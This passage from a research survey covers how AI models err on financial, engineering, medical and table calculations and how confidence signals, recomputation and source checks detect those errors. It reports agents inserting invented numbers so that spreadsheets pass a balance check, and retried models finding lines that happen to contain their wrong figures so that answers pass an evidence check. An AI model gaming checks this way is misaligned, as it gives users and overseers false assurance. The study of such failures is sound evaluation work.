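| Deferred pay: value / binding | 100% / 99.0% | 99.1% / 99.7% | 98.4% / 93.7% |
| Form 13F: value / binding | 97.9% / 81.8% | 97.7% / 82.7% | 92.9% / 65.4% |
| Value passes but binding fails, as a share of failing claims | 82% | 77% | 68% |

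For every agent and type of filing, at least 91.6% of claims passed the value check, so the agents rarely miscopied digits. The pass rate is not evidence that the models can add, because a program did the arithmetic.

Claims with the right value and the wrong binding made up 68% to 82% of all claims that failed any check. The share is high partly because a correct calculation with the wrong inputs or formula is, by definition, a binding error. For example, DeepSeek left out the largest of Jefferies Financial Group's holdings, a fund worth $796.5 million, and correctly calculated the change in value of a holding in Alphabet instead. Excluding all such calculated results lowers the share to 54% to 72%.

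### Totals for a group of managers

The agents did worst on questions about the combined holding of an investment manager and its affiliates. Binding passed for 42% to 49% of these claims, compared with 88% to 100% for questions about one manager's position on the same form. The combined-holding questions make up 11% of the benchmark but produced 172 of the 394 claims with the right value and the wrong binding.

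In half of those 172 claims, the agent had given one manager's holding as the group total. For instance, Claude reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, which was the holding of Jennison Associates alone. The whole group held 28,526,203. Zhu and colleagues record this as a binding error, although a total that leaves out members is an aggregation error. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no affiliate's holdings counted toward the total that quarter, so one manager's holding was the right answer. Some of the claims that passed may therefore come from agents that never tried to add holdings together.

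These rates are uncertain because the questions cover only nine groups. Resampling the groups gives a range of 29% to 68% for Claude's binding pass rate. Limited search may explain some of the errors on Form 13F. In a separate test with template queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions overall but only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions.

Pass rates also depend on the scorer. Fixing errors in an early version of it raised Claude's overall binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims from the three agents. With the sample weighted to represent all claims, the binding pass rate was 88.0% according to the analyst and 90.6% according to the scorer. On group totals, the analyst agreed with 58 of the scorer's 59 failures but rejected 11 of its 14 passes, so the agents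 may do even worse on group totals than the table shows.

### Wrong runs by agents with tools

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest published share of errors attributed to arithmetic. The paper studies how agents fail in order to design a verifier, using all 190 runs marked as wrong in a dataset from the company Snorkel, in which agents use tools to query financial tables. A language model read each run's tool calls and the dataset's explanation of why the run was marked wrong, then assigned one category based on the earliest cause of the wrong answer.

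| Earliest cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Incompatible entities, units or measures | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Error in arithmetic, sign or an accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

One agent queried the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Another divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which it had also retrieved, to get 17.5%. A third calculated −27 + 21 = −6 for a change in Citibank's pension expense, then described the result as an increase of $6 million.

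These percentages are rough. Each label comes from a single model call, and no person checked the labels. Labelling each run by its earliest error also raises the share of source errors, because a run that opens the wrong table and then makes a calculation error is counted only as a source error. Some categories also overlap. For example, one agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, which could be a period error or a comparability error.

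The mix of errors also depends on the tools. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark on retrieving financial data, traced the causes of 46 errors by Claude Opus with reasoning and access to a data tool. The wrong period caused 29 of them (63%), a similar but wrong data series caused nine, and a sign error caused one. The study attributes the period errors to undocumented conventions in the tool, such as how it labels fiscal years. In the count by Guan and colleagues, wrong periods caused only three of 190 errors.

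### Why the counts disagree about arithmetic

Some studies separate arithmetic errors from errors in choosing a formula, while others combine the two. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark on company filings, has a "computation logic" category for answers that start from the right values but apply the wrong formula or arithmetic. Wang's definition of computation is similarly broad.

| Study | Arithmetic slip | Wrong operation | Number from the wrong year |
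|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | computation | computation | selection |
| *Fin-RATE* | computation logic | computation logic | time mismatch |
| Xie and colleagues | computational | conceptual | does not arise |
| Zhu and colleagues | value | binding | binding |
| Guan and colleagues | accounting integrity | financial-model fidelity | temporal integrity |

Wang's 38% to 53% for computation should therefore be compared with two of Guan and colleagues' categories combined, which account for 34 of 190 runs, or 18%. That is still much lower, but the tasks also differ. Wang's models received the relevant excerpt, whereas the agents had to find the data first, and a failure at that stage hides any later errors.

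Wang's percentages also cover only repeated errors, which probably include few slips, so they are weaker evidence of poor arithmetic than they appear. The FINCHAIN count is more direct evidence that models without a calculator make many numerical mistakes, though the questionable rounding example is a caveat to that count.

Different definitions explain an even larger gap in scale errors. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) had ten small open-weight models copy figures from filings, with no calculation involved. Each model saw three pages and had to give the value, its scale, the page and a verbatim quote containing the number. A program checked that the quote was on the page and contained the value. Across 1,000 questions per model, 944 wrong answers passed this check. Of these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13%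 were for the wrong item.

Scale errors made up only 3% to 4% of the confident errors in Wang's study. But Wang's grader accepts answers off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and Nandula's does not. Many of Wang's questions also ask for ratios or percentage changes, where a scale error in both numbers cancels out. Nandula's study also uses "confident" differently, to describe a wrong answer that passes the evidence check.

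### Whether the problem has moved to choosing the numbers

A calculator removes arithmetic slips, so errors in choosing numbers and formulas make up a larger share of the total even if the model chooses no worse than before. Nandula also found binding errors in small models when there was nothing to calculate. The high share of binding errors in NumTrace therefore does not mean that newer models have become worse at reading filings.

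The strongest models now make few value or binding errors on ordinary financial statements. In NumTrace, more than 98% of the claims by Claude and GPT-6 Astra about these statements passed each check. Their remaining errors are concentrated in questions such as the group totals, where an agent has to work out which managers to include, find their filings and add up the right rows. For these models, the main difficulty seems to have shifted from arithmetic to choosing the right figures.

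It is unclear how much of this comes from the calculator and how much from better models, because none of these counts compares the same model on the same filings with and without a calculator. The mix of errors also differs for questions that are not based on filings. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, formula errors became more common as the questions became harder, while errors in extracting numbers stayed rare. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese certification exams and counts only arithmetic mistakes as calculation errors, missing or incorrect knowledge was the most common cause of failure.

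### Financial models that take hours to build

Choosing the right inputs is harder when one answer contains thousands of linked calculations. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building complete financial models in spreadsheets, such as a forecast of a company's three main statements. Experts graded the results on ten of the 25 tasks, which took human professionals an average of 18 hours each. The humans scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. The graders would have rebuilt one of the ten human spreadsheets from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

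Krumdick and colleagues describe recurring errors without counting them. The agents combined unrelated quantities in one formula and linked forecasts to the wrong periods. They also typed in fixed values where the spreadsheet needed formulas, so later changes to the assumptions had no effect. In several cases, an agent inserted an implausible, invented number to make a balance sheet balance. A monitor that tests only whether the two sides are equal would pass such a spreadsheet.

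Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) present a different benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance*. It has 220 investment research questions, and the best frontier model, Claude Fable 5, met 49.2% of the grading criteria. That score covers written analysis as well as numbers, so it is not a rate of numerical error.

### Whether a monitor would have caught the errors

These error counts cannot show how well a confidence monitor would have worked. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent once per question and recorded no confidence scores. If they had sampled GPT-6 Astra eight more times on the Point72 group question, its answer of 256 shares might have come back all eight times or only three. The 190 runs in the FinVerify count are all wrong, so nobody could calculate a false alarm rate or an AUROC from them.

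The counts are relevant to repeating a calculation as a check, because NumTrace's value check does roughly that for calculated numbers. All 394 claims with the right value and the wrong binding pass the value check by definition. In 37 of them, the number also equals the reference answer. For example, one agent was asked about a 50% limit in Apple's statement for fiscal 2022 but took it from the statement for 2024, where the limit happened to be the same. A grader that compares only the final numbers would mark this answer as correct.

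Nandula's study comes closest to testing a monitor, because its evidence check does not use the correct answer. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line of Bank of America's filing but answered −2,874, from one column, instead of the correct 3,145, from the next column. The answer passed the check because the quote was genuine and contained the reported digits.

Nandula also told models which check they had failed and let them try once more. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. That number rose significantly for four of the ten models. Phi-4 turned 16 of its 177 retried answers into wrong answers that passed. A model can do this by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Reasoning modes helped more, lowering the number of wrong answers that passed from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 110 to 61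 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

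## Error counts from scientific questions and general tables

When a model answers questions about company filings, its arithmetic errors are hard to tell apart from errors in choosing numbers, because it has to find every figure itself. Engineering exam problems mostly state their quantities, so the model only has to choose a method and carry it out. Questions about large tables may require only a simple sum, but over hundreds of rows.

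### Engineering and physics

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates engineering problems from 150 templates that also compute every intermediate value. The 2026 version tests eleven models on 2,250 problems without tools. Among the best models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, while the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 80.8%.

Three experts each read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and chose the most fundamental error in each. They labeled it a calculation error only if the answer's setup, formula, units and signs were all correct. The table gives the majority label.

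| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No error found | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Calculation errors make up 87 of the 137, or 64%. The share of answers containing a calculation error may be higher, because an answer that also has a wrong formula is counted as a wrong formula. Arithmetic and sign errors made up only 1% in the count of failed agent runs on financial tables, but those agents had tools and had to find their own data. Calculation errors accounted for 88% of the experts' readings on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones, where wrong formulas rose to 28%.

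Calculation errors made up 29 of GPT-5.4 mini's 39 errors, but offering the model a Python interpreter did not improve its score. On 450 problems, it scored 86.2% without an interpreter and 85.9% when Gull and colleagues offered one. Using the interpreter was optional for every model, so GPT-5.4 mini may have done many of these calculations without it. Turning on its reasoning mode raised the score on the same problems to 96.4%.

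Gull and colleagues ran the four weakest models three more times, and each model's overall accuracy barely changed. The error rate is therefore stable, but it is unclear whether the same slips would recur, because a model could give different wrong answers each time.

A program also recomputed the calculations that the models wrote out. It flagged at least one calculation as wrong in 0.6% to 23% of *correct* answers, depending on the model, and an expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags. A small error can disappear when the model rounds its final answer.

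Calculation errors are also the largest category in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending research in theoretical physics. When five models had to extend the research without tools, 123 of their 295 errors were calculation errors and 70 were conceptual. The calculation category is broader here, since it includes algebra, signs and enumeration. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the fewest errors, made nine calculation errors without tools and two with them, while its conceptual errors rose from two to four. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that tools mainly remove execution errors.

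In *CMPhysBench* (2025), which tested 17 older language models on condensed matter physics, every model misused concepts or physical models more often than it made mathematical or logical errors.

### Medical and everyday calculations

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed counts for medicine in *From Scores to Steps*. They used 940 cases from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient note and computes a clinical value such as kidney function. Llama 3.1 8B attempted the cases in four ways: with written reasoning alone, with Python code, with a lookup of the relevant formula, and with both code and lookup.

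| Errors | Reasoning alone | Code | Formula lookup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |

Code removed about four fifths of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce the formula errors. It reduced unit conversion errors much less than the formula lookup did, probably because a retrieved formula also specifies its units. One answer can have several error labels, and the language model that assigned them agreed with experts on arithmetic errors only 74% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so the changes between columns are more informative than the totals.

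One of their cases shows how a wrong formula can escape a lenient grader. A patient has a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, and the question asks for the corrected sodium. The right formula gives

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2.$$

The model instead computed 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. The arithmetic is right, and the result is within the original benchmark's 5% tolerance, so the benchmark marks it correct. When Wang and colleagues required every step to be correct, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 62.7% to 43.6%.

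In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave 500 everyday calculations to five chat systems that were free to use in October 2025. The systems got 45% to 63% right, though newer models would probably do better. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors, calculation for 33%, wrong formulas for 13% and wrong assumptions for 12%. The rounding share is high because answers had to match every digit the reference calculator displayed. For example, a body mass index of 31.8 counted as an error because the exact value, 31.874, rounds to 31.9.

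Some of the calculation errors may also come from ambiguity in the questions. In one example, a 35-year-old has $40,000 saved, adds $500 a month until the age of 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues point to a slip in the growth of the first $40,000, which Grok calculated as $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. But that explains only $48 of the roughly $46,000 gap. Grok's total is correct to the cent if each year's $6,000 is added at the start of the year instead of the end. The question does not specify the timing, and a model that tends towards one reading may well use it on every run.

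### Unit conversions

None of the EngTrace answers that experts read received a majority label of unit error, ORCA's share of unit errors rounds to zero, and *CMPhysBench* reports at most six per model. These low counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the EngTrace grader also accepts answers that differ from the correct one by a standard conversion factor, such as metres to millimetres. An answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 can therefore pass without reaching the experts.

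Unit errors are more common when the source and the formula use different units, as they often do in medicine. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model entering a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre into a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre. The correct input is about 1.5, so the model's input is almost 90 times too high.

Errors can be far larger in physics. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs and other software stores them. One graph plots the square of a coupling, which measures the strength of an interaction. Sometimes the model and the software both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. If the graph shows $10^{-16}$, the coupling is $10^{-8}$, so leaving out the root makes the answer wrong by a factor of 100 million. Checking dimensions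 would not reveal this error because the coupling has no units. The developers fixed the problem by having the model report the plotted value and name the quantity, while the software did the conversion.

People make these mistakes too, including in benchmarks. Wang and colleagues discarded 108 of the 1,048 original MedCalc-Bench cases, some because the question asked for seconds and the reference answer was in milliseconds. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, one of which multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it. Some errors that earlier studies attributed to models were therefore errors in the reference answers.

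### A total over a hundred rows

Suppose a model reads each row of a table correctly with probability 0.99, and errors in different rows are independent. Unless errors happen to cancel out, a total over 100 rows is right only if all 100 readings are right:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

For 1,000 rows, the chance of getting the total right is below 1 in 20,000. To get the 100-row total right 95% of the time, the model could misread only about one row in 1,950.

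In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues use the same formula to explain how accuracy falls when reasoning models count. They scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models how many there were. When models answered directly, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for 20, even in a short text. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

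The models' activations suggest why. A model that answers directly takes in all the records at once, and its internal representations of neighbouring counts overlap. A reasoning model lists the records one by one and keeps a running count. This works better, but the count is wrong if the model misses a record, and it misses more records in longer texts.

Independent errors do not explain every failure. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count repeated items in a plain list. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exact up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range. Across 294 measurements, accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% as the list grew by about a tenth of the model's limit. If each item carried the same independent risk of error, the list would have to become about seven times as long for accuracy to drop that far, since $\ln 0.2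 / \ln 0.8 \approx 7.2$. Models therefore seem to lose track at a certain length.

That limit also depends on the format. One frontier model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

### Finding the rows and adding them up

A model can get a total wrong because it is missing rows or because it adds poorly. *TableRouter* (2026) isolates the second cause by giving models exactly the rows they need for 45 questions, nearly all of them counts. When the prompt also included the computed count, sum and average, Qwen2.5-7B answered 18 more questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 15 more, so both had often failed despite having all the right rows. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gained only three correct answers, which could be chance.

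*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on longer inputs. A model must classify many short texts and then answer questions about the whole set, such as how many have a given label. Giving four models the correct labels raised their scores by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant items and counting them.

Scores fall as the input grows. Most models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 93% of questions that combine several documents at 32,000 tokens, 81% at 128,000 and 60% at 200,000.

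A low score does not always mean many wrong numbers, because a model can also lose points through refusals and empty replies, which are easy to notice without a monitor. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the Oolong questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2 had the lower overall score, but it gave wrong answers to only about 15% of all questions, compared with about 46% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions at that length because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

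### Leaving the sum to a program

A program can add a million rows without skipping any. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) gives a small example in which a model trained on table questions had all the figures it needed but reported an average of 918.67. A model that wrote code for the same question got the correct answer, 922.

*OpenTableRAG* (2026) answers questions over a company's production tables, which have a median of 150,994 rows. With either GPT-6.1 Terra or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy was lower on the larger half of the tables than on the smaller half, but still above 60%. Most errors came from picking the wrong table.

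Delegating the arithmetic also changes which questions are hard. In *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026), models that read tables as text kept failing on averages even when the rows were simple to select, which suggests that the arithmetic was the problem. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), models write a query in the database language SQL and the database does the arithmetic. Averages were the easiest type of question in this benchmark, with a mean score of 0.71 out of 1 for returning the right figures, compared with 0.53 for sums. Models did worst on questions that combine several tables before aggregating, and no model answered any of these fully correctly.

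Code can also make answers less accurate if the program receives incomplete data. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and code execution for questions about transcripts of role-playing games, such as how often the players cast a spell. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. A search returns only the best-matching passages, so a count based on them can miss relevant events elsewhere in the transcript.

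*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's past actions in a ledger and runs small programs to count them. Rerunning the programs for 2,459 questions reproduced every result exactly. But the ledger does not record exit codes, the numbers that show whether a command failed, so even a correct program returns the same wrong answer to most questions about failed commands every time it runs.

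### Which aggregation errors repeated sampling exposes

In the earlier example of summing 100 rows, suppose the model instead drops each row with probability 0.01, at random on each run, and the user's answer is missing only row 17. The chance that another run drops only row 17 is $0.01 \times 0.99^{99}$, or 0.4%. If the amounts all differ, eight further samples will almost certainly contradict the answer.

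However, at least one of the eight samples will nearly always contradict a correct answer too. The right total appears in only 37% of runs, so all eight samples match it about once in 3,000 cases. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would flag nearly every answer. The share of matching samples is more useful, because about three in eight will match a right answer and usually none will match a wrong one.

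Counts are harder to monitor because dropping any one row gives the same wrong result. The model gives the correct count, 100, with probability 0.366, but answers 99 with probability 0.370 and 98 with probability 0.185. Since the most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples and taking the most common answer does not fix the error.

Other errors are caused by the table or the question, so their cause is present on every run. If Apple's income statement includes its subtotal and a model adds up the whole column, the model gets 34,550 + 27,601 + 62,151 = 124,302, twice the right figure. In the table, the model is assumed to make the last three mistakes on every run.

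| Aggregation error | Repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Random rows missing from a sum | totals that differ from run to run |
| Random rows missing from a count | mostly 100, 99 and 98 |
| Subtotal added in with its own items | the same doubled total |
| Empty cells treated as zeros in an average | the same low average |
| "After 2020" taken to include 2020 | the same total, with a year too many |

The group totals in NumTrace for which agents gave a single manager's holding may belong with the last three, but nobody resampled them.

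Errors in simple counting can be systematic. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B counted short lists of common words. At three odd lengths, it was right 5%, 25% and 0% of the time, but a linear probe on its activations recovered the correct count at least 75% of the time at every length. The errors depend on the list's length, which doesn't change when someone repeats the question.

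### Confidence signals on table questions

No published study appears to have measured how well confidence signals detect each kind of error on these tasks. The closest, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026), breaks results down by type of question. It tests models from 2024 and 2025 on two benchmarks, WikiTableQuestions and the harder TableBench. Besides the usual signals, it tests agreement across formats, where the monitor checks whether a model's answers match when it receives the same table in four file formats.

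| AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B, WikiTableQuestions | Llama 3.3 70B, TableBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, TableBench | GPT-4o mini, TableBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Agreement across four formats | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

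Agreement did better than self-assessment for every model, and Gemini's P(True) tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The comparison is not exact, because Voss scored each method on its own answers. For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, the majority answer from five samples was right 80% of the time, while the single answer with stated confidence was right 69% of the time.

Llama answered 60% of counts and sums correctly in the four-format test, compared with 83% of lookups. Agreement across formats detected errors equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.73. This is mildly encouraging for aggregation, but the errors on counts and sums include both random omissions and misread questions. Voss sorted the errors with a simple rule and found that aggregation errors were the largest group for all four models in that count, but did not compute an AUROC for each kind of error.

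There is even less evidence on medical calculations. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested confidence on medical exam questions, most of which presumably need knowledge more than arithmetic. The probability of the model's top option had an AUROC of 0.78 on a standard question set and 0.46 on a much harder one, where the model often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples.

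Combining signals helped on tables. For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, agreement across formats reached 0.73, agreement among samples reached 0.74, and the two combined reached 0.81, so they must detect partly different errors. Changing the format may expose a miscount that depends on how the rows are separated, as with the commas and section signs. Changing the format is less likely to expose the doubled Apple total, because the subtotal stays in the column in all four formats.

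## Recomputing the answer with a program

When a model makes the same mistake every time, comparing repeated answers cannot expose it, but redoing the sum with a program can, provided the mistake is in the sum. The model can write a program and leave the arithmetic to an interpreter, the software that runs the program. A monitor can extract the equations from a finished answer and evaluate them. Alternatively, a separate verifier can go back to the question and the filing, write its own program and compare the results. The table applies each method to the wrong answers about Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, which were 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars.

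| Wrong answer | Model writes the program | Monitor evaluates the stated equation | Verifier recomputes from the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61,151 (dropped carry) | does not arise | caught | caught |
| 6,949 (subtraction) | passes | passes | caught if it adds |
| 57,467 (total for 2024) | passes | passes | caught if it picks 2025 |
| 34,550 (item left out) | passes | no equation to evaluate | caught if it includes both items |
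| 283,111 (cost of goods sold added) | passes | passes | caught if it leaves that cost out |
| −62,151 (wrong sign) | passes | passes | caught if it enters expenses as positive |
| 62,151 thousand (wrong scale) | passes | passes | caught if it reads the heading |

Only the dropped carry is purely an arithmetic error. In every other row, a program can run without errors on the wrong inputs or the wrong formula. If the model's program adds the 2024 figures, 31,370 and 26,097, it returns 57,467, and the equation "31,370 + 26,097 = 57,467" is true. A verifier catches this mistake only if it works out from the question that the period is fiscal 2025. If it takes the period or the figures from the answer, it will also get 57,467.

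A verifier that matches only the date can pick the wrong period. Apple's results release on Business Wire has two columns for periods ending September 27, 2025, one for the quarter and one for the year. A verifier that reads the quarterly column adds 8,866 and 7,048, gets 15,914, and rejects the correct answer for the year. Hall and colleagues report a similar case in which their system checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for fiscal 2026.

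### Programs written by the model

Two papers from November 2022 established the idea of leaving the arithmetic to an interpreter. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as Python code with named variables. For Apple, the model would set one variable to 34,550 and another to 27,601, then add them. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) did nearly the same. The table shows results for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

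| Study | Questions | Accuracy, written steps | Accuracy, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | ConvFinQA | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | TAT-QA | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | school word problems | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | the same problems with large numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |

For the last row, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. They compared 25 pairs of written solutions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, so in most cases the model had a workable plan but got the arithmetic wrong. The programs also scored 11 points lower on the large numbers. Python adds seven-digit numbers exactly, so that drop must come from the programs, the altered questions or their reference answers.

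Chen and colleagues also sampled 40 programs and took the most common result. This raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the school problems but by only 3.6 on FinQA and 1.2 on TAT-QA, probably because the remaining errors on financial questions were often misreadings that the model repeated. The researchers examined 198 failures on TAT-QA and found wrong input values in 47%, wrong logic in 33% and both in 15%. They judged the other 5% to be correct answers.

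More recent studies confirm that a program can easily give the wrong answer even if it runs. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, translated word problems into the programming language Lean. With two operations per problem, 98% of its programs ran and 87% gave the right answer. With five operations, 94% still ran but only 28% gave the right answer.

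*CausalVerify* (2026) tested seven models on writing code to estimate cause and effect in 100 scenarios each. Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed to give the correct result, including 11 that used the wrong time window or scale. Stronger models did much better. When their code ran, the Claude and Gemini models were right at least 93% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o.

A crash is also an unreliable sign that the final answer is wrong. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), where a model could run several pieces of code while solving a problem, 64% of the wrong responses contained code that failed, but so did 39% of the correct ones. The model often recovered after an error message, but it had no such prompt to reconsider when wrong code ran without an error.

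On table questions, the program also has to select the right rows. *ProgramTab* (2026) examined 200 errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that most came from faulty Python code or database queries, including queries that filtered the table incorrectly. GPT-4o mini largely avoided these errors.

### Evaluating the equations in an answer

If the model has already answered in prose, a monitor can search the text for statements such as "34,550 + 27,601 = 61,151" and recompute the left side. This takes almost no computation and needs neither the filing nor a second model. The check works only if the model writes the calculation in a form the monitor can recognise.

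Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's written solutions, which raised accuracy on school math problems from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to rigid text processing that missed many of the calculations. Accuracy rose to 71.6% when the model wrote a program instead.

Other checks on the text look for contradictions. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a system that searches for sets of small Python checks. One check tests whether the final number matches a result stated near the end of the answer, and another rejects answers with several different final results. All seven wrong Apple answers would pass both checks if the model stated its wrong number consistently within each answer.

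*Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), a study by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, provides the best measurement of how often stated equations expose an error. It used 2,400 answers included with FinanceBench, which came from running 16 configurations of 2023 models on each of the 150 open questions. Human reviewers had already graded 1,135 of the answers as correct, 528 as incorrect and 737 as refusals. The study's checks used no language model and had no access to the reference answers. The results below cover the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, of which 31.2% were wrong.

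| What triggers the flag | Answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated calculation does not evaluate | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| The number is not on the cited page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| The number is nowhere in the filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| The number is not on the cited page and arithmetic cannot reconstruct it | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

An answer with a false equation was wrong 91% of the time, but the equation check caught only 4% of all errors. The percentages imply about 22 flagged answers, 20 of them wrong, so the 91% figure is uncertain (95% interval roughly 71% to 99%). The other 96% of wrong answers contained either no equation that the check could read or only true ones. Tesseract Academy recommends blocking any answer that fails this check, which seems reasonable for the models it tested.

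The precision may not hold for a better model. The two false alarms were about 0.2% of correct answers. If that rate and the recall stayed the same but the model's overall error rate were 4%, only about half of the flagged answers would be wrong. Small slips that disappear in rounding can cause such false alarms, as they did in Gull and colleagues' engineering study.

### Looking for the number in the source

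The same study shows how much a source check depends on which text it searches. The median filing contained 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page. A wrong number therefore often appears somewhere in the filing by coincidence, and searching the whole document caught only 3.6% of errors. The answers flagged by this search were wrong slightly less often than the average answer.

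Searching only the cited page caught 57.4% of errors. If a company withheld every answer this check flagged, it would still give 60.5% of the answers, and 78.0% of those would be correct, up from 68.8%. But the cited page is the one FinanceBench lists as evidence. A deployed monitor has only the passages the system retrieved, which may come from the wrong page, so it would probably catch fewer errors.

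The check also flagged about 31% of correct answers. Many financial answers are ratios or averages that don't appear in the filing, and for 32 of the 51 questions with a numerical reference answer, the cited page did not contain that answer. Precision also depended heavily on the model's accuracy. It was 93% for a configuration that got 78% of its answers wrong, and 21% for one that got 11% wrong.

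Tesseract Academy tried to reduce these false alarms by excusing any number that simple arithmetic could produce from the cited numbers. This excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including nearly all of the wrong ones. With 69 numbers on a page there are 2,346 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference, a product and two ratios, so almost any number is close to one of the results. Apple's 6,949 would pass because it is the difference between two figures in the table. The study calls the rule "anti-informative" because the excused answers were wrong more often than the rest. But only nine answers were not excused, two of them wrong, so it is safer to conclude that the rule excuses almost everything.

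The consultancy also audited the benchmark's reference answers. FinanceBench gives each answer in two files, and in 15 of the 51 numerical cases the two values differ by a factor of exactly 100, as with 1.9% and 0.019. An automatic grader that uses the second file could mark a correct percentage as wrong. Wang's tolerance for answers off by a factor of 100 avoids this problem. The benchmark's page numbers start at zero, so a program that treats them as ordinary page numbers opens the page before the right one.

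### Rebuilding the formula from the claim

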